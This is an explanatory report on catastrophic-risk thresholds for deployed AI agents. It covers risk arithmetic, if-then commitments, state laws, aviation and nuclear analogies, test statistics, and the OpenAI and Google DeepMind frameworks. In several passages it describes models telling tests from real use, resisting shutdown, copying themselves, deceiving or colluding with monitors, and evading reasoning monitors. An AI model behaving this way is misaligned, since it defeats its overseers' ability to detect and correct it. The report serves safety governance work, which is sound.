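# Catastrophic-Risk Thresholds for Deployed AI Agents: What Triggers a Halt or an Escalation

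## What is a catastrophic-risk threshold, and what is different about agents?

A catastrophic-risk threshold is a limit that a company or government sets in advance for an AI system. Training, release or ordinary use may go ahead unless the system crosses that limit. If it does, someone must add protection, stop the work, or escalate the decision to a person with more authority. "Catastrophic" means very large-scale harm, measured in deaths, injuries or economic damage, and each set of rules has its own figure for it.

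A chat model takes in text and returns text. An agent is an AI model with software around it that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes relatively limited human intervention in its definition, and most of the difficulties below come from that. A tool is anything the agent uses to read information or to act, such as a web browser, an email account, a customer database or a payment service. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts the agent into use, and the tool provider owns a service that the agent uses. These may be three different companies.

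### From a harm to a response

A well-made threshold links five things: a harm to avoid, a probability of that harm that people will tolerate, a capability that makes the harm possible, a measurable indicator, and a response fixed in advance. A single example with invented numbers illustrates all five.

When criminals break into company networks and extort money, the harm is the victims' loss. For the tolerable probability, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a limit on how much an AI system may raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage. A simpler version combines size and likelihood into a single expected loss. For example, the limit might be that a new model may add no more than 100 million dollars a year to victims' expected losses.

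Getting from that limit to a capability takes a risk model, meaning an account of the route from what the AI can do to the loss. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a short one:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose that without the model, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, each causing a loss of 5 million dollars, for a total of 50 million. With the model, they make 2,000 attempts and 3% succeed, for a total of 300 million. The model has added 250 million in losses, far over the limit of 100 million. At 2,000 attempts, the added loss reaches that limit when the success rate is 1.5%, so the capability threshold should describe a model just good enough to raise criminals to that rate.

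An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the stages' chances of success. In a three-stage attack, the stages might be: getting in, spreading through the network, and carrying off the data. Chances of 20%, 25% and 20% give the original 1%, and raising them to 30%, 40% and 25% gives 3%. The overall chance triples although no single stage's chance doubles, so a developer who tested one skill at a time could easily think that little had changed.

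Nobody can measure how often criminals will succeed in the future, so the developer needs an indicator. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated corporate network in which agents attempt a 32-step attack. They consider this the best public proxy, but say it does not directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed. The developer might then decide that a model crosses the threshold if it completes a set number of the 32 steps without help.

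The last step is the response. The developer might sell such a model only to security firms it has vetted. Anterola and colleagues represent release conditions with a multiplier, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safety training. If vetting lowers the multiplier to 0.3, the added loss falls from 250 million dollars to 75 million, which is below the limit of 100 million. The remaining 75 million is called the residual risk. If no safeguard had brought the loss below the limit, the response would have been a halt.

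The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate for AI. Koessler and colleagues note that American aviation regulators can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and engineers have methods for checking such a claim. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what the best available risk modelling is. One reason it gives is that developers of general-purpose AI can't specify failure modes in advance, as nuclear and aerospace engineers can. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrative, and when they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

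For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies write down a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to check. In 2024 they found that companies only set capability thresholds and left the harm and its probability vague. If nobody has stated how much risk is tolerable, an outsider can check whether a model crossed a threshold but not whether the threshold is in the right place.

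(Regulators also use a cruder stand-in, the amount of computing that went into training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues regard such figures as a filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, and that seems right, since computing is only loosely related to danger.)

### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

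Together, the indicator and the response form an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and where necessary the developer delays release or further training until they are. His example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Because practical tests are usually easier than the real crime, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, which requires the protections once tests show that a model is close to the capability, without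 waiting until it clearly has it.

Part of the appeal of thresholds is political. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can both agree to a threshold, because it requires only testing unless a model develops the dangerous capability.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed before the end of the year, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote an early guide to the concept. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a voluntary international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe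 risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Separately, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own.

Twelve developers now publish a framework, according to a September 2026 count in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also counted twelve nine months earlier: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Four companies joined the original sixteen signatories after the summit, so twelve of the twenty have published the framework they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that, as of December 2025, Samsung had published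 a framework for AI that runs on its devices, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and the other six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing comparable.

Not every framework contains a full if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the commitments as vague enough that outsiders struggle to predict what a company would do.

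Companies also rewrite their frameworks, so a response "fixed in advance" holds only until the next version. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version of a framework to the next and classed 75% of the changes as weakening or removing a commitment. Language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution, but the imbalance is large enough to matter. The law has begun to limit such changes slightly. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

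### Two occasions for applying a threshold

These frameworks deal almost entirely with periodic assessments, in which the developer tests a model at set points (during training, before release and at intervals afterwards) and decides whether to train it further or release it. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two judgements. The developer first judges whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm if no safeguards were added. If it does, the developer then judges whether the planned safeguards make training or release acceptable.

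The other occasion arises while an agent is running, when the decision is whether an action or session may continue. The evidence is telemetry, the records the agent produces: tool calls, network traffic, spending, and the model's written reasoning before it acts. A trigger is an observable condition, often in those records, that sets off a response fixed in advance. The response may be to block one action, escalate to a person, or halt. A halt can stop an agent, a training run, a release or a whole service, temporarily or permanently.

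A live check has all five links, at a smaller scale. Suppose the vetted security firm from the earlier example sets an agent to probe a client's network. The client's machines are the agent's authorised scope, meaning the systems it may use and the actions it may take for the task. The agent then connects to a machine that belongs to somebody else. The harm is now a break-in at one outside company. The tolerable probability is close to zero, the capability is no longer in doubt, and the indicator is an address in a network log. The response is to cut the connection, suspend the session and call an engineer.

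Passing the periodic assessment doesn't settle whether a particular session should be halted or escalated, partly because the assessment deals in rates. A developer that judges one disastrous session in a million to be tolerable, and then serves five million sessions a day, should expect five disasters a day, and somebody has to catch them. The assessment may already depend on their being caught. In the example, the 75 million dollar figure depended on safeguards working in use, and monitoring is one of those safeguards, so if it fails, the case for the release fails too.

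Tests can also mislead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Even an accurate result covers only the capabilities the developer chose to track. An agent well below every catastrophic threshold can still delete a company's records if it has the password. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) relays a proposal that every capability threshold needs a "safe operating limit" beside it. The idea is sound, but the five dimensions proposed for setting the limit (capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics) are much too broad for an engineer to use in deciding when to cut a connection.

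Live checks can't replace the periodic assessment either, because they work only where someone is monitoring the model. Once someone steals a model, or its developer releases it for download, it runs on other people's machines and the developer receives no telemetry. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds before deployment, as well as keeping standing options for human takeover, reduced functions, rollback and shutdown. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it surveyed had relatively stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment.

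### What an agent adds to a chat model

When a chat model gives dangerous advice, a person still has to decide to carry it out, which leaves time between the output and the harm. An agent can send the money, delete the files or publish the code itself, and a reviewer who reads the log an hour later may be unable to undo the action. A trigger for irreversible actions therefore has to fire before the tool runs, based on what the agent is about to do.

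Agents also run for a long time. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a 20-step task goes wrong about 2% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 63% of the time. A developer who tested only the short task would badly underestimate the risk of the long one.

A deployer can also easily run a thousand agents from one model. They all share its flaws, so they may well fail at the same time. Limits on individual sessions can miss the total. If each agent has a cap of 100 dollars and spends 50, the thousand agents together spend 50,000 dollars without triggering any limit. Agents can also divide a task among themselves, and each session may then look harmless.

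The hardest difference to handle is that an agent's access changes after the test. A developer might assess a model in March with a browser and a scratch folder, and a deployer might connect it to the payroll system in June. This changes what the model can do, even though the model itself is the same. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that a model which seems to lack a dangerous capability in testing might show it when given more tools. Jackson and colleagues argue for assessing the whole system, including its tools, interfaces and surrounding software, because the risk comes from the whole system. The Seoul text requires signatories to consider the context in which a model is deployed, but the signatories are the companies that build models, and the person who later connects a model to a payroll system usually works elsewhere.

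## How much harm, at what probability, is too much?

A usable risk limit must state both how much harm counts as a catastrophe and what probability of one is acceptable. Lawmakers and AI companies have put numbers on the first but almost none on the second.

### The size of a catastrophe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, covers "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California and New York set far lower thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same figures after lawmakers replaced its text with the New York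 State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became law on 27 March 2026 according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with such laws. The framework uses figures close to the statutory ones and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Code of Practice that accompanies it gives a figure. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which the compliance consultancy Emergo by UL quotes, depends on a "significant impact on the Union market". The last row of the table is the British government's scale for national emergencies of any kind, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it.

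| Document | People | Money | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None on the number of incidents |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property | Single incident, by one of three listed routes |
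| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property | Single incident, by the same three routes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion of property damage or losses | Single incident |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | "Significant impact" |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | Any cause |

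A cyberattack that did 20 billion dollars of damage would far exceed the thresholds in California and New York but fall well below the one in OpenAI's main framework. OpenAI says that its other safeguards cover smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the threshold may change.

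The state figures look like the product of bargaining. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) gives 100 or more for the New York bill as legislators first passed it. Neither final text gives a calculation for the figure of 50.

For agents, the conditions matter as much as the figures. Both statutes count a harm only if it arises in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The last two fit agents much better than chat models, but they leave a gap for accidents. If an agent mistakenly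 introduced errors into a hospital chain's dosage tables and 60 patients died, it would have committed none of the listed crimes and evaded no one's control, so the deaths might well fall outside the definition.

The words "single incident" are ambiguous too. If copies of one agent steal 600 dollars from each of two million people, the total is 1.2 billion dollars, but a lawyer could argue that these were two million incidents. OpenAI's main framework counts economic damage, while the statutes count damage to property, and New York's text expressly excludes a fall in share value. The statutes also count serious injuries as well as deaths. OpenAI's compliance document names only deaths, although its wording leaves room for other harms.

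None of these documents sets a probability. Both statutes use the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" and leave each large developer to define its own thresholds. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies also choose their own acceptable level of risk under the European code, but they must express it in measurable tiers of capability and set it before they decide to release. OpenAI's compliance document takes account of "the scale and probability of harm", but its capability tiers set no numerical limit on probability.

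### How older industries set the probability

Regulators derived the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours largely from accident records. Historically, there was roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so regulators set a limit of one system-caused accident in ten million hours. They then guessed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. Less serious failures get looser limits, such as one in 100,000 hours for a failure that makes the crew's work significantly harder.

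In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. No one can observe such a small increase directly, so engineers use proxy targets, including no more than about one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation.

Nuclear engineers check a design against the target using event trees and fault trees. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use these methods on a large scale. An event tree starts from a mishap and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that branch damages the core once in 100,000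 years. Engineers add up the branches to estimate how often meltdowns would happen, without waiting for one.

An accident at a chemical plant near a town may kill two people or two hundred, so safety engineers draw a frequency-number (F-N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the plant's curve must stay below it.

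The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is a line of this kind:

maximum frequency per year = 1/1,000 ÷ N²

Accidents that kill ten or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill a hundred or more at most once in ten million years. Because the formula uses N², where N is the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. With N it would only have to be ten times rarer, so the square builds in a special aversion to large disasters. Britain's Health and Safety Executive instead set a single point in 2001, calling an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major site intolerable if it would happen more often than once in 5,000 years. Operators below that point must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

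The California and New York statutes also use a figure of fifty deaths, so a legislature that wanted to add a probability could start from the British one. Borrowing a probability is harder at the scale of harm in OpenAI's main framework. Extended to 1,000 deaths, the Dutch line allows one accident in a billion years.

### Arguments over a limit for AI

The main advantage of a numerical limit is that it shows how much risk a company is asking other people to bear. OpenAI's main framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leadership makes the final decision on what is sufficient. A company that makes this judgement when its model is finished and a competitor is about to release has a strong incentive to be lenient. CSET similarly argues that fixing tiers in advance stops companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. A number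 would also let a company compare biological and cyber risks in the same unit and spend its safety budget where it would reduce risk the most.

A numerical threshold would also be easier for the public to debate than the phrase "sufficiently minimize". The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the final decision on acceptable risk "requires inclusive public discourse" and is not purely technical.

The main objection is that the inputs are hard to estimate, as described above. According to the Forum, the few numbers that exist for AI often come from asking experts. Deliberate misuse makes estimation harder still. Aviation safety deals mainly with accidents, but AI developers have to worry about people who look for weak points on purpose, and a failure rate measured on ordinary users is a poor guide to how often those people will succeed. When the estimate is this uncertain, a strict limit may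 only encourage the developer to adjust its assumptions until the model passes, and changing one guess from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would often be enough.

Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition of prohibiting some risks whatever their probability. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat certain risks as intolerable in every case, so they ban them instead of managing them. This approach suits deliberate decisions, such as a company's decision to offer a model that designs pathogens, because a government can forbid them. But it can't usefully forbid a one-in-a-million mistake, and mistakes are a large part of the problem for agents working in other people's systems.

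Newer quantitative models are meant to improve the estimates, and Jackson and colleagues compare two of them. One maps scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe each is. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it, so analysts can revise the whole estimate when a new test result or incident comes in.

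Dependencies between safeguards can greatly change the risk. Suppose a developer has two safeguards and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if half the tricks that defeat the first also defeat the second, both fail once in 200 attempts, which is 50 times as often. To build a network, the developer has to write that link down, but they still have to estimate how strong it is, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for such models.

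They also describe a more modest method that adapts nuclear-style assessment to AI and gives risk bands with stated assumptions. For now, this seems the more honest output. Such a model can show which guess matters most, which is useful even if the total is unreliable.

### Absolute and marginal limits

An absolute limit caps risk measured against a fixed starting point, while a marginal limit caps only the risk a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already download a model that is as good at planning attacks as a new one, the new model's developer must still restrict it under an absolute limit. The developer may not have to under a marginal limit, because the criminals gain almost nothing from the new model.

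A good argument for the marginal version is that a careful developer that keeps to an absolute limit when others don't may lose its customers to a careless one and leave the public no safer. The Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a limit set in 2023 and never revised would gradually stop matching current threats.

A limit set relative to existing risk can let total risk drift upward, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model may add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise it to 2.6 times its starting level without any developer breaking its limit. One irresponsible release can also raise the baseline for everybody else.

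OpenAI's main framework combines a fixed baseline with a standard that can change in response to other developers. It tracks a risk only if people could not have caused the same harm with existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021". But the company may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

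The last of these conditions is easy to meet. If the competitor blocks no dangerous requests, blocking one in ten is enough to be more protective. The condition about overall risk ought to be the main constraint, but it has the same weakness as any marginal test, because once the competitor's model has been released, a second unprotected model may add little risk.

Other companies made different choices. In June 2025 the Forum found that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge models before safeguards, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a model with what was already available. Meta's comparison included other frontier models, so each release by a competitor could raise its baseline. (Some of these policies have changed since.)

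SB 53 partly addresses drift. It excludes harm from information that people could already find in substantially similar form, but only if they could find it in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competing chatbot gives the same one. The exclusion covers only information and has no equivalent for an agent's own conduct, so a developer can't escape the definition just by pointing out that some other agent could have carried out the same cyberattack.

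A fuller answer would follow aviation by limiting the total risk from the whole industry and giving each developer a share of it. An authority would need the power to assign those shares. The Forum doubts that companies can sustain fixed limits without industry-wide or international standards.

### What clean test runs can prove

If a regulator did set a probability limit, the obvious way for a developer to show that its agent meets it would be to run the agent many times and count serious failures. For a very low limit, this would take a discouragingly large number of runs.

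If p is the chance of a serious failure in one run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the agent fails less than about once in 1,000 runs.

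Now suppose that the agent makes a million runs a year and that 1 serious failure in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe. Then:

catastrophes per year = runs per year × failure rate × share of failures that become catastrophes

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of catastrophes per year is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. A perfect score on 3,000 tests can't rule out a failure rate that high.

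The failure rate must be below 1 in 10 million to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, a limit only twice as strict as the British one for accidents that kill 50 people. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 30 million runs without a failure, thirty times as many as the agent will make in a year of real work. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million. If the automatic checker detects only half of all failures, a developer who has seen none needs 60 million runs.

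These calculations are optimistic because they assume that the runs are independent and that the tests resemble real use. Neither assumption holds for agents. A developer who runs 30 test scenarios 100 times each has 3,000 runs but may have learned about only 30 situations. If the agent behaves much the same way each time it faces a given situation, the rule of three applies to the 30 situations, not the 3,000 runs, and the developer can conclude only that the agent fails in fewer than about one situation in ten. Deployed agents may also share a memory or a set of files, so one agent's error can become the starting point for the next agent's run.

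The second assumption fails because deployers connect new tools after the test and because, as the previous section described, some models can tell a test from real use. An input that makes the agent fail might also turn up only once in ten million ordinary requests, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time. OpenAI's framework reflects much of this by treating any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in the world.

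The most useful number to reduce is the share of failures that become catastrophes. If live monitoring stops all but one in a million failures from becoming catastrophes, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible. But someone then has to show that the monitoring is that good, and a one-in-a-million claim is as hard to test for a monitor as for an agent.

### Capability as the substitute

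Aviation faced the same problem with software. Nobody can test a flight-control program for a billion hours, and engineers have no failure rates for lines of code as they do for valves. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets how rigorously developers must write and check a program according to how bad a failure would be, without requiring a failure probability.

AI companies have similarly fallen back on capability thresholds. A tester needs millions of runs to show that a behavior is rare, but only a few to show that a model is capable of it. A model that completes a dangerous task in 12 of 20 attempts clearly has the capability. OpenAI's main framework tracks a risk only if the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.

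Capability is a better proxy for some risks than for others. If the danger is that a criminal will use the model for help, the model's ability to provide that help is a large part of the risk, so a capability threshold is a sensible place to stop and add protection. Capability is a much weaker guide to the risk of an agent's own rare mistakes. Any agent that can make a payment can make a wrong one, so the risk depends on how often it does so and whether anyone catches the error in time.

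## Which capabilities do frontier developers treat as thresholds?

The companies that train the most capable models mostly set thresholds for the same three dangerous capabilities: helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Agents raise at least two more concerns, that they can work for a long time without direction and that they may evade human oversight. The companies disagree about how to treat these, and most attach much weaker consequences to them than to the first three.

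### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still dates from April 2025. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026, saying that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by mid-November, and it still uses the old labels. On 5 November it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

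OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical capability opens an unprecedented route. The table paraphrases the thresholds most relevant to agents.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | With tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal |
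| AI self-improvement | The model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |

The cyber thresholds suit agents well. The Critical threshold explicitly covers a model with tools and is based on what the model can do when a person supplies only the goal.

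The self-improvement threshold is harder to apply because one of its two parts, a sustained faster pace of progress, can be confirmed only after it has happened. OpenAI's example of that pace is a jump like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. If the company watched for four months before deciding that the pace was sustained, it would already have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 rate. The other part, the superhuman research scientist, is meant as an early warning, but OpenAI gives no test for it.

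At the High threshold, OpenAI must protect the model against theft. For biological and cyber capabilities, before release it must also have safeguards against misuse. High cyber capability also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, before large-scale internal deployment. The thresholds table has no such requirement for High self-improvement, although a model that does the work of a research engineer would presumably do much of that work on OpenAI's own systems.

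At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is about as plain as company frameworks get, but OpenAI writes the standard itself. Once it has specified the standard and put the safeguards in place, it can resume work without any outsider agreeing that they are good enough. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 with the update unfinished. It set out the required safeguards in a post, *Path to Astra*.

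OpenAI's framework fits agents least well in its research categories, which are capabilities it studies but does not yet treat as thresholds. One of them is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". If a model with this ability is already High or Critical in a tracked category, the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. Autonomy alone triggers no response, so an agent that was mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research could run a company's purchasing for weeks without supervision and cross no threshold.

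Another research category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, to the point of causing severe harm. The listed response is to make this a tracked category, so if OpenAI finds evidence that a model can do these things, it first amends the framework and then does whatever the amended version requires. A third research category, undermining safeguards, includes deceiving overseers and colluding with the models that monitor the agent. If OpenAI finds this capability in a model already rated High or Critical in another category, its argument that the safeguards work must hold despite that capability.

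OpenAI's first framework tracked model autonomy as a category. In 2025 the company split it up, keeping self-improvement and demoting the rest because it considered the threat models too immature. That is a reasonable decision, since a threshold that nobody can test offers little protection. But now the abilities that distinguish an agent from a chat model count toward a threshold only when they come with some other danger.

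One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability is that the harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, which makes the fit worse. An agent that slowly corrupted a bank's records over a year might do enormous damage, but it isn't clear that this harm would qualify, because somebody could have stopped it at almost any point.

When OpenAI needs safeguards against a misaligned model, it must answer each plausible route to severe harm with at least one of five claims: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and other models oversee it reliably, or the system around it denies it the access it would need. For a long-running agent, the first claim is false by design and the last becomes weaker each time someone connects a new tool, so safety depends largely on alignment and oversight. OpenAI suggests good ways to test oversight, such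 as having testers train a hostile agent and checking whether the monitor catches it. It asks for a "high recall rate", meaning that the monitor should catch most harmful behaviour, but gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, seems right to complain that the safeguards sections generally leave out the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

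At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. In late July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of a Financial Times story. The framework stayed in force, but no single team now works solely on assessing those risks.

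The company's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, comes closer to a threshold for agents. It sets three tiers for loss of control. At the middle tier, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor that reads its written reasoning. At the top tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI labels these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement, and attaches no particular response to any of them. Its general rule is not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it merely couldn't rule this out, which is a useful practice.

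### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, applies to Google DeepMind's models. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that a model is unlikely to cross the level unnoticed between full assessments.

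For cyber, a model reaches Google's critical level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold is closer to the real concern than OpenAI's description of skills because it is based on harm. It is also harder to check, since Google publishes neither a figure for "severe" nor a list of tasks that a model at this level could perform. Outsiders would therefore have little basis for disputing the company's assessment.

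The cyber level also assumes that the model is helping an attacker. Google treats an agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative as a case of misalignment, for which the relevant threshold is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches this threshold when it can discover and use facts about the setting it is running in, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that without extra protection Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

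Of the current thresholds, this one probably fits agents best, because it concerns what the model itself might do and can apply before Google has proof of danger. But it is only a tracked level, so Google classes the undermining of human control as significant harm and reserves "severe" for AI research and misuse. Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as having the model build security systems or automate AI research. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. This response is milder than the one for a critical level, which also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

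Google may also accept the risk at this level if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have propensities, or tendencies to misbehave, that would make it dangerous. This exception makes sense in principle, because a model can be capable of causing harm without being inclined to. But Google would have to test the model to learn its propensities, and a model at this level is by definition good at working out its situation, which may well include whether it is being tested.

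Google has two critical levels for AI research. The lower applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" to a pace substantially above historical rates. Like half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, it can be confirmed only after the acceleration has happened. The higher applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google recommends security level 3 for the lower and level 4 for the higher, on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. It recommends only level 3 for the lower partly because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, so someone who stole the model alone would gain less. The same reasoning suggests that testing the model alone would reveal less, and Google's framework calls for tests with suitable surrounding software.

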